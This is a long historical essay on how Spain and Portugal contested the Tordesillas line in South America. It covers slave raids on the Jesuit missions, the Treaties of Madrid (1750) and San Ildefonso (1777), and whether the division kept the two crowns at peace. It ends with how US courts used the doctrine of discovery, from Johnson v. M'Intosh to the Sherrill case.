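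From the late sixteenth century, the settlers of São Paulo sent armed parties inland to look for gold and silver and, when they found none, to capture Indians as labourers. Historians call these men *bandeirantes*, after the *bandeira*, or flag, that a company carried. Many had Indian mothers, and Tupi allies usually outnumbered them on the march. At the Jesuit missions they could capture large numbers of Indians in one place, with almost no firearms to defend them. The raiders began destroying the Guairá missions in 1628. In 1631 the Jesuit Antonio Ruiz de Montoya led some 12,000 survivors from Guairá down the Paraná on rafts, and the Spanish towns in Guairá soon emptied too. The raiders began destroying the missions of Tape in 1635.

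Ruiz de Montoya went to Madrid to ask for permission to arm the Guaraní. The Guaraní were already getting guns when several hundred men from São Paulo, with a larger force of Tupi, came down the Uruguay river in canoes in March 1641. About 4,000 Guaraní met them near a stream called the Mbororé. Perhaps 300 of the defenders had firearms, and the force also had small cannon made of bamboo wrapped in hide. The Guaraní broke up the fleet on the water and then hunted the raiders through the forest for days. São Paulo sent no more large expeditions against the missions in that region, and between 1682 and 1707 the Jesuits founded seven new ones east of the Uruguay.

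The raiders had emptied most of the land they attacked without settling it, and Spain did not resettle it outside the area that the Guaraní defended. The raiders had also learned the routes. Between 1647 and 1651 António Raposo Tavares, who had led the attack on Guairá, travelled from São Paulo to the Guaporé and down the Mamoré, Madeira and Amazon rivers, most of the way round what is now Brazil.

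### The Amazon under one king

From 1580 to 1640 the same king ruled Spain and Portugal, so neither country had much reason to insist on a border between their colonies, though each kept its own administration. When French, Dutch and English traders appeared near the mouth of the Amazon, the king had the Portuguese in Brazil, who were closest, drive them out. The Portuguese built a fort at Belém in 1616 and others upstream in 1623, and the king created new Portuguese captaincies in the area. One of them, Cabo Norte (1637), lay north of the river's mouth, well inside Spain's zone.

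That October Pedro Teixeira started up the Amazon with about 70 soldiers and 1,200 Indians. Two Spanish friars had just come down the river from Quito, which showed that the route was open. Teixeira reached Quito in 1638. His arrival alarmed the Spanish officials there, and they sent the Jesuit Cristóbal de Acuña back with him to report on the river. On the way down in 1639, Teixeira claimed the land for Portugal with a marker, which Cintra places at the mouth of the Japurá, about 2,000 kilometres west of the line.

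Acuña urged Spain to occupy the Amazon, but his account came out in 1641, when Spain was fighting rebels in Portugal and Catalonia. Portugal kept the forts and captaincies that its men had founded while serving a Spanish king. Portuguese missionaries and traders in forest products followed the rivers inland. By the 1690s there were Portuguese Carmelites on the Negro and Jesuits on the Madeira, while Spain's Jesuits held only the upper Amazon, down to roughly the Javari.

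### Gold on both sides

Prospectors from São Paulo finally found gold in the 1690s, in what became Minas Gerais ("general mines"). The main fields were at about 43½° W, inside Portugal's share, so the find did not itself move the border. But it brought a rush of people into the interior, and some kept looking farther west. They found gold at Cuiabá (about 56° W) in 1718 and in Goiás (about 50° W) in 1725.

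Cuiabá mattered most for the border. Canoe convoys carrying supplies from the São Paulo region took months to reach it, but the town survived and paid taxes to Lisbon. Portugal now had a valuable settlement deep in Spain's zone and needed a legal title to it that did not depend on the line.

### Colônia do Sacramento

In January 1680 the Portuguese founded a fort, Colônia do Sacramento, across the Río de la Plata from Buenos Aires. Portuguese and English merchants used it to trade illegally with Spanish America, and much of the silver that Spain tried to keep on the Lima route left through it. In August 1680 the governor of Buenos Aires took the town with an army of mostly Guaraní from the missions.

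| Attack | Result | Settlement |
|---|---|---|
| 1680 | Spain captures the town | Spain returns it under the Treaty of Lisbon (1681) |
| 1704–1705 | Spain captures it | Spain returns it under the Treaty of Utrecht (1715) |
| 1735–1737 | A Spanish siege fails | Armistice |
| 1762 | Spain captures it | Spain returns it under the Treaty of Paris (1763) |
| 1777 | Spain captures it | Spain keeps it |

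Spain could usually take Sacramento when it tried, but three times it gave the town back for reasons that had more to do with Europe than with the town itself. Under the treaty of 1681, the two crowns also sent experts to Badajoz and Elvas to try again to locate the line. The experts disagreed, so the treaty left the decision to the pope, who never made one.

In 1726 Spain founded Montevideo farther down the river, which made Sacramento harder to supply. The Uruguayan diplomat Sampognaro argues in *El Tratado de Madrid de 1750* that Sacramento was useless to Portugal from then on. That is probably too strong, since the smuggling continued, but Portugal could barely defend the port and had good reason to trade it away.

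### Why Portugal stopped arguing from the line

In 1720 the French mapmaker Guillaume Delisle told the Academy of Sciences in Paris that the Portuguese had overrun Spanish and French territory in South America. He relied on longitudes that astronomers had measured on land. His map drew the line from near Belém to the mouth of the Lagoa dos Patos, in southern Brazil, which left Sacramento in Spain's zone. Portugal protested, although by Cintra's calculation even this line put too much southern land in Portugal's zone.

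For two centuries Portugal could answer Spanish complaints by saying that nobody knew where the line was, but Delisle weakened that answer. Furtado (2021) traces the change in Portuguese policy to more immediate causes, the Spanish siege of Sacramento and a French landing on the island of Fernando de Noronha in 1736 and 1737. Afterward, the ambassador Luís da Cunha began to argue from *uti possidetis* ("as you possess"), the rule that each side keeps the territory it actually occupies. The rule suited Portugal because it protected Belém and Cuiabá and, unlike the line, could also be used against the French.

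### The Treaty of Madrid

Spain and Portugal signed the new treaty at Madrid on 13 January 1750. José de Carvajal negotiated for Spain and Tomás da Silva Teles for Portugal, but Alexandre de Gusmão, the Portuguese king's secretary and a native of Santos in Brazil, did most of the planning. *Tratado de Madri de 1750 e sociedade de Cortes* (Giannattasio, 2023) quotes the preamble, in which the crowns explained that their conquests had advanced "with uncertainty and doubt" because nobody had yet established the true limits.

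In the first article of the 1750 Treaty of Madrid, Spain and Portugal cancelled all claims about the line of demarcation based on Alexander VI's bull, the Treaty of Tordesillas, the sale at Zaragoza, or the later treaties of Lisbon and Utrecht. They then set out two principles for the new border: it would follow recognisable rivers and mountains, and each side would keep what it held, except for places they agreed to exchange.

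The border ran from the coast of present-day Uruguay to the edge of the Guianas, following stretches of the Uruguay, Paraná, Paraguay, Guaporé, Madeira and Javari rivers. Portugal kept most of the Amazon basin and the mines of Goiás and Cuiabá. In Asia, *uti possidetis* favoured Spain, which received clear title to the Philippines. Spain had occupied the islands since 1565, although they lay on Portugal's side of the Zaragoza line.

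The main exchange was in the south. Portugal gave up Sacramento and any claim to sail the Río de la Plata, and Spain gave up the land east of the Uruguay River where the Jesuits had seven missions.

Sampognaro thought the treaty of 1750 was a disaster for Spain, which he said signed away more than six million square kilometres for a village. The figure is about right for the land between the old line and the new border, but Spain had never controlled most of it. He also argued that Spain did not need a new treaty, because the old boundary was perfectly fixed in law and Charles V had marked it with a marble column at the site of Belém. But the treaty of 1494 required the two crowns to mark the line jointly, and Charles had put up the column alone. Spain itself agreed in the preamble of the 1750 treaty that the limits were unknown. Carvajal could reasonably think he was trading a claim he could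 not enforce for control of the river that led to Peru's silver.

### The Mapa das Cortes

The negotiators worked from the *Mapa das Cortes* ("map of the courts"), drawn in Lisbon in 1749 under Gusmão's direction. It has no scale and does not show the Tordesillas line or indicate where its longitudes begin. Cintra compared the positions of about 430 places on it with those on a modern map of Brazil.

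He found that the map showed the Atlantic coast south of Cape São Roque accurately for the time, with longitudes typically within about 0.4 degrees. But the mapmakers stretched the coast from the cape west to Belém by 3 degrees. This moved Belém and the usual position of the line too far west, which made more of the interior seem to lie on Portugal's side. They shortened the Amazon upstream by about the same amount, which made the Portuguese part of the valley look smaller and brought the map back to the right longitude where Spanish territory began.

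They also moved the mines, placing Cuiabá 2.5 degrees too far north and 4 degrees too far east, more than 500 kilometres from its real position. A better map was available in Lisbon. The French cartographer Jean-Baptiste d'Anville had finished it for Portugal in 1748, but Portugal did not let it circulate until after the treaty was signed.

| Mining town | D'Anville's map, 1748 | Mapa das Cortes, 1749 |
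|---|---|---|
| Cuiabá | 5° west of the line | ½° east of the line |
| Goiás | 1½° west of the line | 6½° east of the line |

The shift left a large gap in the Chaco, the plain west of the Paraguay River, and the mapmakers filled it with the region's name in very big letters.

Cintra concludes that the errors were deliberate. The best evidence is d'Anville's map, which shows that Gusmão could have had the right positions. For the shortened Amazon, Gusmão's staff only had to choose an existing error that helped them. They copied the French scientist Charles-Marie de La Condamine, who had travelled down the river in 1743–1744 and made an honest mistake. Spain had no reason to suspect his map of favouring Portugal, because he had publicly accused Portugal of trespassing.

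Carvajal at first refused to look at the map. According to Silva Teles, the Spanish side then admired it as a blind man does when he sees the light, and the two men settled nearly the whole border in two meetings. Spain had no better map. Both sides agreed that the written description would be binding and the map only an aid, so the map's distortions did not change the border. But they did make Spain's loss look smaller than it was, which probably helped Carvajal accept it.

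The deception could not last once surveyors explored the territory. In 1749 José Gonçalves da Fonseca set out from Belém to explore the Madeira. *A viagem de José Gonçalves da Fonseca e a cartografia do rio* (Almeida, 2009) reports that his map differed so much from the Mapa das Cortes that it perplexed the Portuguese officials preparing to mark the border. Evidently, some of them did not know what Gusmão had done.

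### The Guaraní War

The treaty let the Portuguese residents of Sacramento choose whether to stay or leave, but the Guaraní of the seven missions had to move to Spanish territory with the Jesuits. They could take their movable goods but had to leave their houses, churches and fields to Portugal. The encyclopedia entry *Madrid, Treaty of (1750)* puts their number at 30,000.

Guaraní leaders wrote to the governor of Buenos Aires that God had given them the land and that they had built the towns with their own hands. They could not believe that the king meant to give their homes to the Portuguese. Their grandparents had fought off Portuguese raids, and the Guaraní had helped Spain capture the Portuguese fort at Sacramento. In 1753 armed Guaraní turned back the surveyors at Santa Tecla. Spain and Portugal each sent an army the next year, but floods, lack of fodder and Guaraní attacks forced both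 to withdraw.

On 10 February 1756, at Caiboaté, the Spanish and Portuguese armies together attacked a Guaraní force armed mostly with lances, bows and a few bamboo cannon. They killed about 1,500 people in little more than an hour and lost fewer than ten of their own men. They occupied the missions that spring, and thousands of the inhabitants went into the forest or across the Uruguay River.

Even then the exchange did not go through. The Portuguese commander would not take over missions whose people might come back, and Portugal kept Sacramento. The treaty had also lost its supporters. Pombal, the new chief minister in Lisbon, and Charles III, who became king of Spain in 1759, both disliked it. Both governments found it convenient to blame the Jesuits for the revolt, although the order, after protesting, had told its priests to obey. On 12 February 1761, the two crowns annulled the 1750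 agreement in the Treaty of El Pardo and brought the earlier treaties back into force. This allowed the Guaraní to return to their missions and made the Tordesillas line the legal boundary again.

### The settlement of 1777

Portugal continued to treat the 1750 border as valid, and between 1752 and 1776 it built a chain of forts along the border, from Tabatinga on the Amazon to Príncipe da Beira on the Guaporé. In the south, the fighting that began in 1762 ended with a large Spanish expedition that captured Sacramento and the island of Santa Catarina in 1777.

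Spain and Portugal made peace at San Ildefonso that October. Spain kept Sacramento, both banks of the Río de la Plata and the seven missions, and gave back Santa Catarina. Farther north the border was much the same as in 1750. In his 1837 preface, published with the text in *Tratado preliminar sobre los límites de los estados pertenecientes a las Coronas* (2003), Pedro de Ángelis judged the treaty better for Spain than the earlier one. In the south it clearly was, since Spain now had both Sacramento and the missions, which the earlier treaty had exchanged for each other.

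The negotiators also tried to keep the two sides apart by reserving a strip of neutral ground along the border, where neither could build a town, a fort or a guard post. They told the commissioners who would mark the border to avoid quarrels that did not affect places people already used.

A border drawn along rivers also proved hard to locate, as the line of longitude had been. The treaty followed a river called the Igurey and then another that would "perhaps" be the one people called the Corrientes. The commissioners could find neither. Félix de Azara, who worked on the Spanish side, proposed two other rivers, but this allowed the Portuguese to propose different ones, and the Portuguese eventually stopped taking part. De Ángelis thought they delayed on purpose, because a finished border would have obliged them to give land back. He was writing in Buenos Aires, whose government had inherited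 Spain's claims, but the Portuguese did stand to lose forts on the west bank of the Paraguay.

In 1801, during a short war in Europe, a small band of settlers from Rio Grande seized the seven missions, with help from some of the Guaraní. The peace treaty did not return the missions to Spain, and they are in Brazil today.

### Treaties or neighbours

The historian Tamar Herzog thinks accounts like this one give too much weight to wars and diplomats. According to Harvard University's summary of her book *Frontiers of Possession*, farmers, nobles, missionaries, settlers and Indians made the borders by negotiating and sometimes fighting over land. In a review titled *The Contentiousness of Contingent Boundaries*, del Castillo (2016) calls this a bold redefinition of the two empires' territorial history.

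Herzog's argument depends on how lawyers understood possession. Someone who used land while his neighbours kept quiet could later claim that they had consented. People therefore had to object whenever a rival grazed cattle, cut wood or baptised Indians on land they thought was theirs. They sent petitions and complaints to officials who often had no other source of information, and the crowns then used these documents in their arguments. On this view *uti possidetis* did not settle much in 1750, because the two sides still disagreed about what counted as possessing a place.

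This account fits the interior well. The prospectors went to Cuiabá and the Carmelites to the Negro without a treaty, and the negotiators of 1750 mostly accepted what such people had done. It also helps to explain why the exchange of the missions failed, since the Guaraní who lived there refused to leave. Sacramento fits less well, because the governors of Buenos Aires and their Guaraní soldiers captured it repeatedly, and diplomats in Europe returned it to Portugal in 1681, 1715 and 1763.

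In *Tordesillas, Slavery and the Origins of Brazilian Inequality*, Laudares and Valencia Caicedo (2023) compared places in Brazil on either side of the old line. They found that the density of slaves in 1872 was 3 per cent higher on the Portuguese side, and they link this difference to greater income inequality there today.

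## Did the division keep Spain and Portugal at peace?

Spain and Portugal went a hundred years without a war before 1580, but they later fought over Sacramento for almost a century. If the division of the ocean was responsible for that earlier peace, it should at least have kept the crowns from going to war over their overseas claims. It would still have been useful if it only made armed clashes rarer or led the crowns to settle them through talks.

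### Wars and clashes, 1475–1801

| Date | Conflict | Did it concern the division? |
|---|---|---|
| 1475–1479 | War over the Castilian throne, with fighting off Guinea and in the Atlantic islands | Partly: both crowns also claimed Guinea |
| 1522–1529 | Portuguese attacks on Magellan's men, then war between the garrisons in the Moluccas | Yes |
| About 1534 | Spanish and Portuguese settlers fight at Iguape, in southern Brazil | Yes |
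| 1568–1569 | Portuguese blockade of Cebu | Yes |
| 1580–1583 | Philip II conquers Portugal and the Azores | No: succession |
| 1628–1641 | Raids from São Paulo on Spain's Jesuit missions | Indirectly: the raiders wanted captives, but took them on Spain's side |
| 1640–1668 | Portugal's war of independence | No |
| 1680 | Spain captures Sacramento | Yes |
| 1704–1715 | War of the Spanish Succession; Spain captures Sacramento | Partly |
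| 1735–1737 | Spanish siege of Sacramento | Yes |
| 1762–1763 | Spain invades Portugal and captures Sacramento | Partly |
| 1773–1777 | Fighting in southern Brazil; Spain captures Sacramento | Yes |
| 1801 | Spain invades Portugal; Portuguese settlers seize the seven missions | Only in America |

The table leaves out threats of war and attacks on Muslim ports in North Africa. According to World History Encyclopedia, Castilians briefly occupied Santiago, in the Cape Verde Islands, during the fighting of the 1470s.

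After 1494 the two crowns fought five wars in Europe, beginning in 1580, 1640, 1704, 1762 and 1801, none of which began over the dividing line. Fights that began over the line stayed overseas, unless the crowns were already at war for another reason.

### From 1494 to 1580

The two crowns fought no war over their overseas claims in these years, which is a good record for neighbours expanding so quickly. Their subjects fought in at least three places, and the talks of 1524 failed, but the sale of 1529 ended the dispute over the Moluccas.

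The 86 years of peace between Tordesillas and Philip II's invasion look less remarkable when compared with the period before the treaty. Álvarez Palenzuela, in *Relations between Portugal and Castile in the Late Middle Ages*, describes five rounds of war between 1369 and 1399, mostly about who should rule one kingdom or the other. The crowns then avoided open war for more than seventy years, until 1475, before anyone had divided the Atlantic. Truces and a peace treaty in 1431 helped them do so.

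### The union and the war of 1640–1668

King Sebastian of Portugal died in battle in Morocco in 1578 without children, and the elderly great-uncle who succeeded him died in 1580. Philip II of Spain claimed the throne through his mother, a Portuguese princess, and sent an army to take it. Spain and Portugal shared a king for the next sixty years and so could not go to war with each other, which means the period does not show whether the treaty kept the peace.

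The union did not stop their subjects from fighting, as the raids on the missions show. It also blurred the division in Asia. In 1606 a Spanish force from Manila captured Ternate, which the Portuguese had lost to its ruler thirty years earlier. Philip III put the island under the government of Manila, although his grandfather had sold Spain's claim to it.

In December 1640 a group of nobles in Lisbon overthrew Portugal's Spanish government and made the Duke of Braganza king as John IV. Many Portuguese resented Spanish taxes and demands for troops, and thought the union with Spain had brought Dutch attacks on their colonies. The war that followed lasted 28 years and consisted mostly of raids and sieges along the land border. Spain could spare a large army only after it made peace with France in 1659, and the Portuguese defeated its main invasions in 1663 and 1665. In 1668 Spain recognised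 Portugal's independence and kept Ceuta, which had stayed loyal to the Spanish king. The peace did not settle the boundary in America.

Most Portuguese colonies accepted John IV with little fighting. Neither crown sent a fleet against the other's colonies in America, though Salvador Correia de Sá, a former governor of Rio de Janeiro, proposed an attack on Buenos Aires. Portugal needed its ships against the Dutch in Brazil and Angola, and Spain was also fighting France and the Catalans. South America was therefore fairly quiet during the longest war the two crowns ever fought, and they evidently did not need a working treaty to leave each other's colonies alone.

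### The wars over the Río de la Plata

From 1680 the division failed the first two tests. The crowns still negotiated, and Spain returned Sacramento three times. In a 1750 treaty they agreed that Spain would have the town, but they annulled the treaty in 1761. Spain did not secure Sacramento and the north bank of the river until the peace of 1777, after it had captured the town again.

European alliances made these disputes more dangerous. When Portugal joined Britain, Austria and the Dutch against Philip V of Spain in 1703, its allies promised it Spanish border towns and the north bank of the Río de la Plata. The immediate cause of the break between Spain and Portugal in 1735 was the arrest of the Portuguese ambassador's servants in Madrid. Spain invaded Portugal in 1762 because Portugal would not abandon its alliance with Britain. In each case Sacramento was an obvious place for Spain to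 attack, and the unsettled boundary gave Spain a claim to keep what it captured.

### The case for the treaty

War was a real danger when the envoys began to negotiate. Martín (2026), in *The role of the distribution of power as an incentive for competition*, notes that in January 1493, before Columbus returned, Ferdinand and Isabella made a treaty with France partly to keep it neutral if they fought Portugal. That year the Portuguese parliament approved more warships, and John II was preparing Almeida's fleet. The Treaty of Tordesillas in 1494 removed the new islands as a reason to fight, but the monarchs still quarrelled with John over the Portuguese throne. They kept threatening him over his plan to make his illegitimate son king, and there are poorly documented reports of Castilian troops near the border until 1496.

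Castile also kept to its side where doing so cost money. Its merchants had sent fleets to Guinea in the 1470s, and its colonists later wanted African slaves. Yet the Spanish crown mostly bought captives through Portuguese merchants instead of seizing posts on the African coast. In the 1480s the war against Granada took up Castile's soldiers and money, which is how Martín explains its restraint in that decade. Castile still sent no fleet to contest Guinea after Granada fell in January 1492. This suggests that treaties restrained Castile, though mainly the one of 1479, which Tordesillas left in place.

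When one crown's voyages strayed into the other's zone, or threatened to, the crowns usually protested before they fought. Vicente Yáñez Pinzón, who had captained one of Columbus's ships in 1492, took possession of part of the Brazilian coast for Castile early in 1500, a few months before Cabral arrived. Castile made him governor of it but never settled it or pressed the claim. In 1506 he was preparing to look for a western passage to the Spice Islands, but Davenport reports that the voyage was postponed because the king of Portugal protested. Ferdinand's planned expedition to the Moluccas in 1512 did not sail either.

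Portugal's behaviour between 1504 and 1506 is also telling. Isabella's death had set Ferdinand against his son-in-law Philip for control of Castile, and Martín regards these years as Portugal's best chance to weaken its neighbour. Portugal did not use them to take anything in Castile's part of the Atlantic. Instead, it asked Pope Julius II to confirm the treaty. (Martín also counts the marriage of the Portuguese princess Isabella to Charles V among Portugal's moves in these years, but it took place in 1526.)

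### The naval articles of 1552

The crowns came closest to a joint defence of their empires in 1552. French privateers had been attacking both crowns' ships. Charles V was about to go to war with France again, and he asked Portugal to combine its patrols with his. Portugal had been reluctant to offend France, but the French had just captured several rich cargoes on the way from Lisbon to Flanders. Charles's side argued that the raiders were robbers, not a French royal fleet, so Portugal could punish them without breaking with France.

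Davenport found no signed copy of the articles, but a Portuguese chronicle describes them in detail.

- Portugal would keep twenty small ships close to its coast and four larger ones farther out. Another eight would guard the Algarve, and ten would go to the Azores each April.
- Spain would send ten ships to the Azores each April. It would also keep four or five off Galicia and guard the Strait of Gibraltar, and half of the Azores squadron would cruise off Cape St Vincent all year.
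- Portuguese ships bound for Africa and Brazil would leave in armed convoys in January, March and September. Ships going to the Spanish Caribbean could sail with them.
- Each crown's ships would help the other's when they needed defending.

Portugal was to provide 42 ships, and Spain 14 or 15 besides the guard at Gibraltar. The Azores belonged to Portugal but mattered to both countries, because the fleets from America, Africa and India all passed them on the way home. Spain's treasure ships depended on the waters there being safe.

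The articles show that each crown could trust the other's armed fleets on its most valuable routes. That would have been harder if either had expected the other to seize its colonies, so the division may have helped. But the articles do not mention the line, and the French attacks are enough to explain why the crowns agreed to them.

### Marriage and France

Álvarez Palenzuela credits the good relations after 1479 to the treaty and the "proximity of kinship". The two royal families intermarried eight times between 1490 and 1552. Manuel I married two daughters of Ferdinand and Isabella and then their granddaughter Eleanor. In 1525 and 1526 John III and Charles V married each other's sisters. The next generation added two more marriages, in 1543 and 1552.

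These ties gave the courts regular contact and made a war embarrassing. They probably helped keep the fighting in the Moluccas from spreading to Europe. But the families had intermarried for centuries without preventing war, and a marriage could also give one king a claim to the other's throne. John I of Castile invaded Portugal in 1384 on behalf of his Portuguese wife, and Philip II's claim in 1580 came from the marriage of 1526.

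Later marriages did not prevent war either. Manuel's widow, Eleanor, married Francis I of France in 1530, and her brother Charles was at war with Francis again by 1536. In 1729 the Spanish and Portuguese courts exchanged princesses on the Caya, a border river, and six years later Spain besieged Sacramento. The queen of Portugal was the Spanish king's sister when Spain invaded in 1762, and the wife of Portugal's regent was the Spanish king's daughter when it invaded again in 1801.

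Fear of France also explains only part of the peace. In 1536, ten years after Charles had married John III's sister, Portugal let French raiders use its harbours and islands to attack Spanish treasure fleets. Davenport thinks Portugal hoped this would protect its own ships. A few years later Charles could not persuade John to help keep the French out of Canada. Spain put up with this partly because it could not risk making another enemy while fighting France. After 1700 Spain had a French royal family and was usually France's ally, while Portugal was usually Britain's. Wars between Spain and Portugal then became more common, as we would expect if fear of France had helped keep the peace.

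Martín credits the peace mostly to the wider balance of power and argues that the treaties only channelled the rivalry for a time. His best example is Morocco. The crowns divided their claims there again at Sintra in 1509, but in 1510 and 1511 Ferdinand still planned to take Tetuán over Portuguese objections. He postponed the campaign because of war in Italy. The theory's weakness is that it can fit almost any outcome, since it treats both attack and restraint as rational ways to seek security.

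### Routes, profits and distance

For most of the sixteenth century the two crowns made their money in different places. Portugal's ships went round Africa for spices, and Spain's crossed the Atlantic for silver and gold. Either crown would have needed a large fleet to attack the other's main colonies, and would have put its own trade at risk.

The treaty is part of this explanation, because the division helped send the ships in different directions, though winds, earlier voyages and existing forts would have done much of that anyway. The explanation also fits the clashes well. The crowns observed the line most easily where few people wanted to cross it, and their subjects fought where both had reached the same place, in the Moluccas, the Philippines, southern Brazil and the Río de la Plata.

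### Quarrels that came from the line

In the Moluccas, the division gave Spain a reason to fight that it would otherwise have lacked. The Portuguese reached the islands almost ten years before Magellan's men, so Charles V would have had a weak claim if the first European crown to arrive kept a place. The line let him argue that the islands were his anyway.

In a smaller example, Spaniards living at Iguape refused Portuguese demands to leave or accept the king of Portugal's authority. When the Portuguese attacked, the Spaniards beat them and then plundered the Portuguese settlement of São Vicente. Iguape lies at about 47½° W, so it could fall on either side of the line under a reasonable reading of the treaty.

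Portuguese maps that placed the line west of Buenos Aires gave the founders of Sacramento a legal argument. Portugal also wanted a port near Spain's silver and might have built one without a treaty. The line probably made this quarrel harder to end, since each crown could hold out for a more favorable measurement.

### What would separate the causes

The best evidence that the treaty kept the peace would be private records of a king who wanted to attack, could have done so, and gave the treaty as his reason for holding back. Most surviving statements about the line come from letters in which one crown was trying to persuade the other. In one rare case, an adviser warned Philip II that the treaty barred him from settling the Philippines, and Philip went ahead.

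Another approach is to look at periods when one cause was missing. After 1700 the two crowns had a treaty but no common fear of France, and the peace broke down. Between 1399 and 1475 they had no agreed division of the ocean, and the peace mostly held. They were at war from 1640 to 1668, yet their American colonies saw little fighting. All three comparisons suggest that the line was not the main cause of peace, but they are rough because much else changed between the periods. The causes cannot be separated at all for 1497 to 1580, when the treaty, the marriages, the separate routes and the danger from France all operated together.

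The case that the treaty kept the peace is therefore strongest for the 1490s, when it settled a dispute that could have led to war. Much of the later peace would probably have held without it.

### Violence against the inhabitants

The table covers only relations between the two crowns, so it omits Hernán Cortés's conquest of Mexico in 1519–1521 and Francisco Pizarro's conquest of Peru in the 1530s. In Hispaniola, war, forced labour and disease had reduced the native population from perhaps several hundred thousand in 1492 to fewer than 30,000 by 1514. The treaty put no limit on conquest or forced labour. Because it reserved each zone for one crown to conquer, a people under attack could less easily find an ally in a rival European power.

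Cooperation between the crowns could harm other peoples. Because Spain left the African coast to Portugal, Portuguese merchants became the main suppliers of slaves to Spanish America. In the 1750s the two armies fought together for the first time in South America, driving the Guaraní from their homes to enforce a peace treaty between the crowns.

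## The doctrine of discovery and the Vatican statement of 2023

In 1823 the US Supreme Court ruled that European nations had gained rights over Native American land by finding it before other Europeans did. Lawyers call this rule the doctrine of discovery. Many Indigenous activists and some legal scholars trace it to the papal bulls of the fifteenth century. The Vatican repudiated the doctrine in March 2023.

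A king could claim land by discovery without a grant from the pope, but only if his ships reached it first. Vitoria had rejected both papal grants and discovery as grounds for taking land that already had owners.

### The land sales behind *Johnson v. M'Intosh*

In July 1773 chiefs of the Illinois nation sold two large tracts of land to a group of British subjects for $24,000. In October 1775 Piankeshaw chiefs sold two more, along the Wabash River, for $31,000. The second group of buyers included Lord Dunmore, the governor of Virginia. The American Revolution kept the buyers from taking possession, and between 1781 and 1816 they repeatedly asked Congress to confirm their purchases, without success.

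The United States sold 11,560 acres in Illinois to William McIntosh in 1818. Thomas Johnson, one of the 1775 buyers, died in 1819, and his son and grandson sued McIntosh for the land. Their case reached the Supreme Court as *Johnson & Graham's Lessee v. McIntosh*, usually cited as *Johnson v. M'Intosh*. Both sides agreed that the Piankeshaw had owned the land outright, had discussed the sale in public for a month, and had understood the deed. The legal scholar Eric Kades later compared the land records and found that the two sides' tracts did not overlap, so they had probably arranged the dispute to get a ruling. No Native nation took part in the case.

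### Marshall's reasoning

Chief Justice John Marshall wrote the opinion. He began by saying that title to land depends on the law of the country where it lies, so he had to consider the rules his own government had adopted as well as abstract justice.

He then explained where those rules came from. European nations all wanted American land and needed a principle to keep them from fighting over it. They agreed that discovery gave a government title against other European governments, and that the government could complete this title by taking possession. Because other Europeans had to stay out, only the discoverer could acquire the land from its inhabitants. Britain passed this right to the United States after the Revolution. Virginia, whose charter covered Illinois, ceded its claim there to the federal government in 1784.

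The inhabitants kept what Marshall called a right of occupancy. As the "rightful occupants of the soil", they could go on using it as they chose. But they had lost part of their sovereignty, and they could not sell full title to anyone except the discovering government. That government could sell the land while they still lived on it, but the buyer had to wait until the government ended their right of occupancy "by purchase or by conquest". On this reasoning, the chiefs could not have given Johnson a title that an American court would recognise, and McIntosh won.

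Marshall called it an "extravagant" pretension to turn the discovery of an inhabited country into conquest, and conceded that the limit on sales might be contrary to natural right. But most property in the country depended on the rule, and he thought a conqueror's courts could not question it. He also excused the rule by describing the Indians as "fierce savages" who lived by war and hunting and would have left the country a wilderness. That description fits the facts of the case poorly, since the Indians had sold land by written deed after a month of public talks.

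Marshall could have decided the case on narrower grounds. In 1763 George III had forbidden his subjects to buy Indian land in the west, and both groups of buyers were British subjects. The tribes had also since ceded the same land to the United States without setting aside the buyers' share. He used both points only as additional arguments.

### English charters and the pope's grant

Marshall mentioned the pope only in passing, to say that Spain "did not rest her title solely on the grant of the Pope" but also argued from discovery. He added that Portugal claimed Brazil by discovery too, which is doubtful because Portugal had relied mainly on the treaty of 1494 and later on occupation.

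Most of Marshall's evidence came from English charters. In 1496 Henry VII authorised John Cabot to take possession of countries unknown to Christians. In 1578 Elizabeth I gave Humphrey Gilbert the right to "heathen" lands that no Christian ruler actually possessed. James I granted a strip of America from sea to sea in 1609. Marshall listed several more grants and noted that Indians were living on the land in each case.

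The English wording resembles that of Alexander, who had also excepted only lands that Christian rulers held. Cavedon, in *Did Pope Alexander VI Authorize England's Colonization of North America?* (2023), cites the view that Henry's letters to Cabot partly imitated the bull. Henry seems to have borrowed the pope's language but ignored his grant, since he was sending Cabot into waters that the bull had closed to everyone without Castile's permission.

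### *Tee-Hit-Ton* and the question of payment

For a time the Supreme Court gave the right of occupancy more weight. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), Marshall wrote that discovery gave only the sole right to buy what the inhabitants were willing to sell. In *Mitchel v. United States* (1835), which the law professor Joseph Singer sets beside the later cases, the Court called the Indian right "as sacred as the fee simple of the whites". (Fee simple is full private ownership.)

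The Court took a much harsher view in 1955. The Tee-Hit-Tons, a clan of about 65 Tlingit people in Alaska, claimed more than 350,000 acres in and near the Tongass National Forest. In 1951 the federal government had sold the timber on this land to a private company. The clan asked for compensation under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes.

In *Tee-Hit-Ton Indians v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court refused to award the Tee-Hit-Tons compensation. Justice Stanley Reed wrote that Indian occupancy was "not a property right" unless Congress had recognised it as ownership, and that Congress could end it without paying. The Tee-Hit-Tons had argued that Russia never took their land and that they had their own developed rules of ownership. The Court answered that they had used the land much as nomadic tribes did elsewhere.

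Reed derived his rule from *Johnson*, but Marshall had decided in that case only who could buy land from a tribe. Nobody had asked whether the government had to pay for tribal land it took. In 1971 Congress settled most Alaska Native land claims with a statute that granted Alaska Natives about 44 million acres and nearly a billion dollars.

### The Oneida and the city of Sherrill

The Oneida once held about six million acres in central New York. In 1788 they ceded most of it to the state and kept 300,000 acres, which the federal government guaranteed in 1794. In 1790 Congress had barred sales of tribal land without federal consent, but New York kept buying. By 1920 the Oneida in the state had 32 acres left. In 1985 the Supreme Court let them claim damages for one illegal purchase, made in 1795.

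In 1997 and 1998 the Oneida Indian Nation bought land in the city of Sherrill on the open market. The land lay inside the old reservation, and the tribe had last held it in 1805. The Nation argued that the purchase had revived its sovereignty there, so it owed the city no property tax. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument by eight votes to one in *City of Sherrill, New York v. Oneida Indian Nation of New York* (2005). Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg reasoned that New York had governed the area for two centuries, that more than 99 per cent of its people were not Indian, and that the Oneida had waited too long to go to court. She gave little weight to the fact that the Court had confirmed only in 1974 that federal courts could hear such claims.

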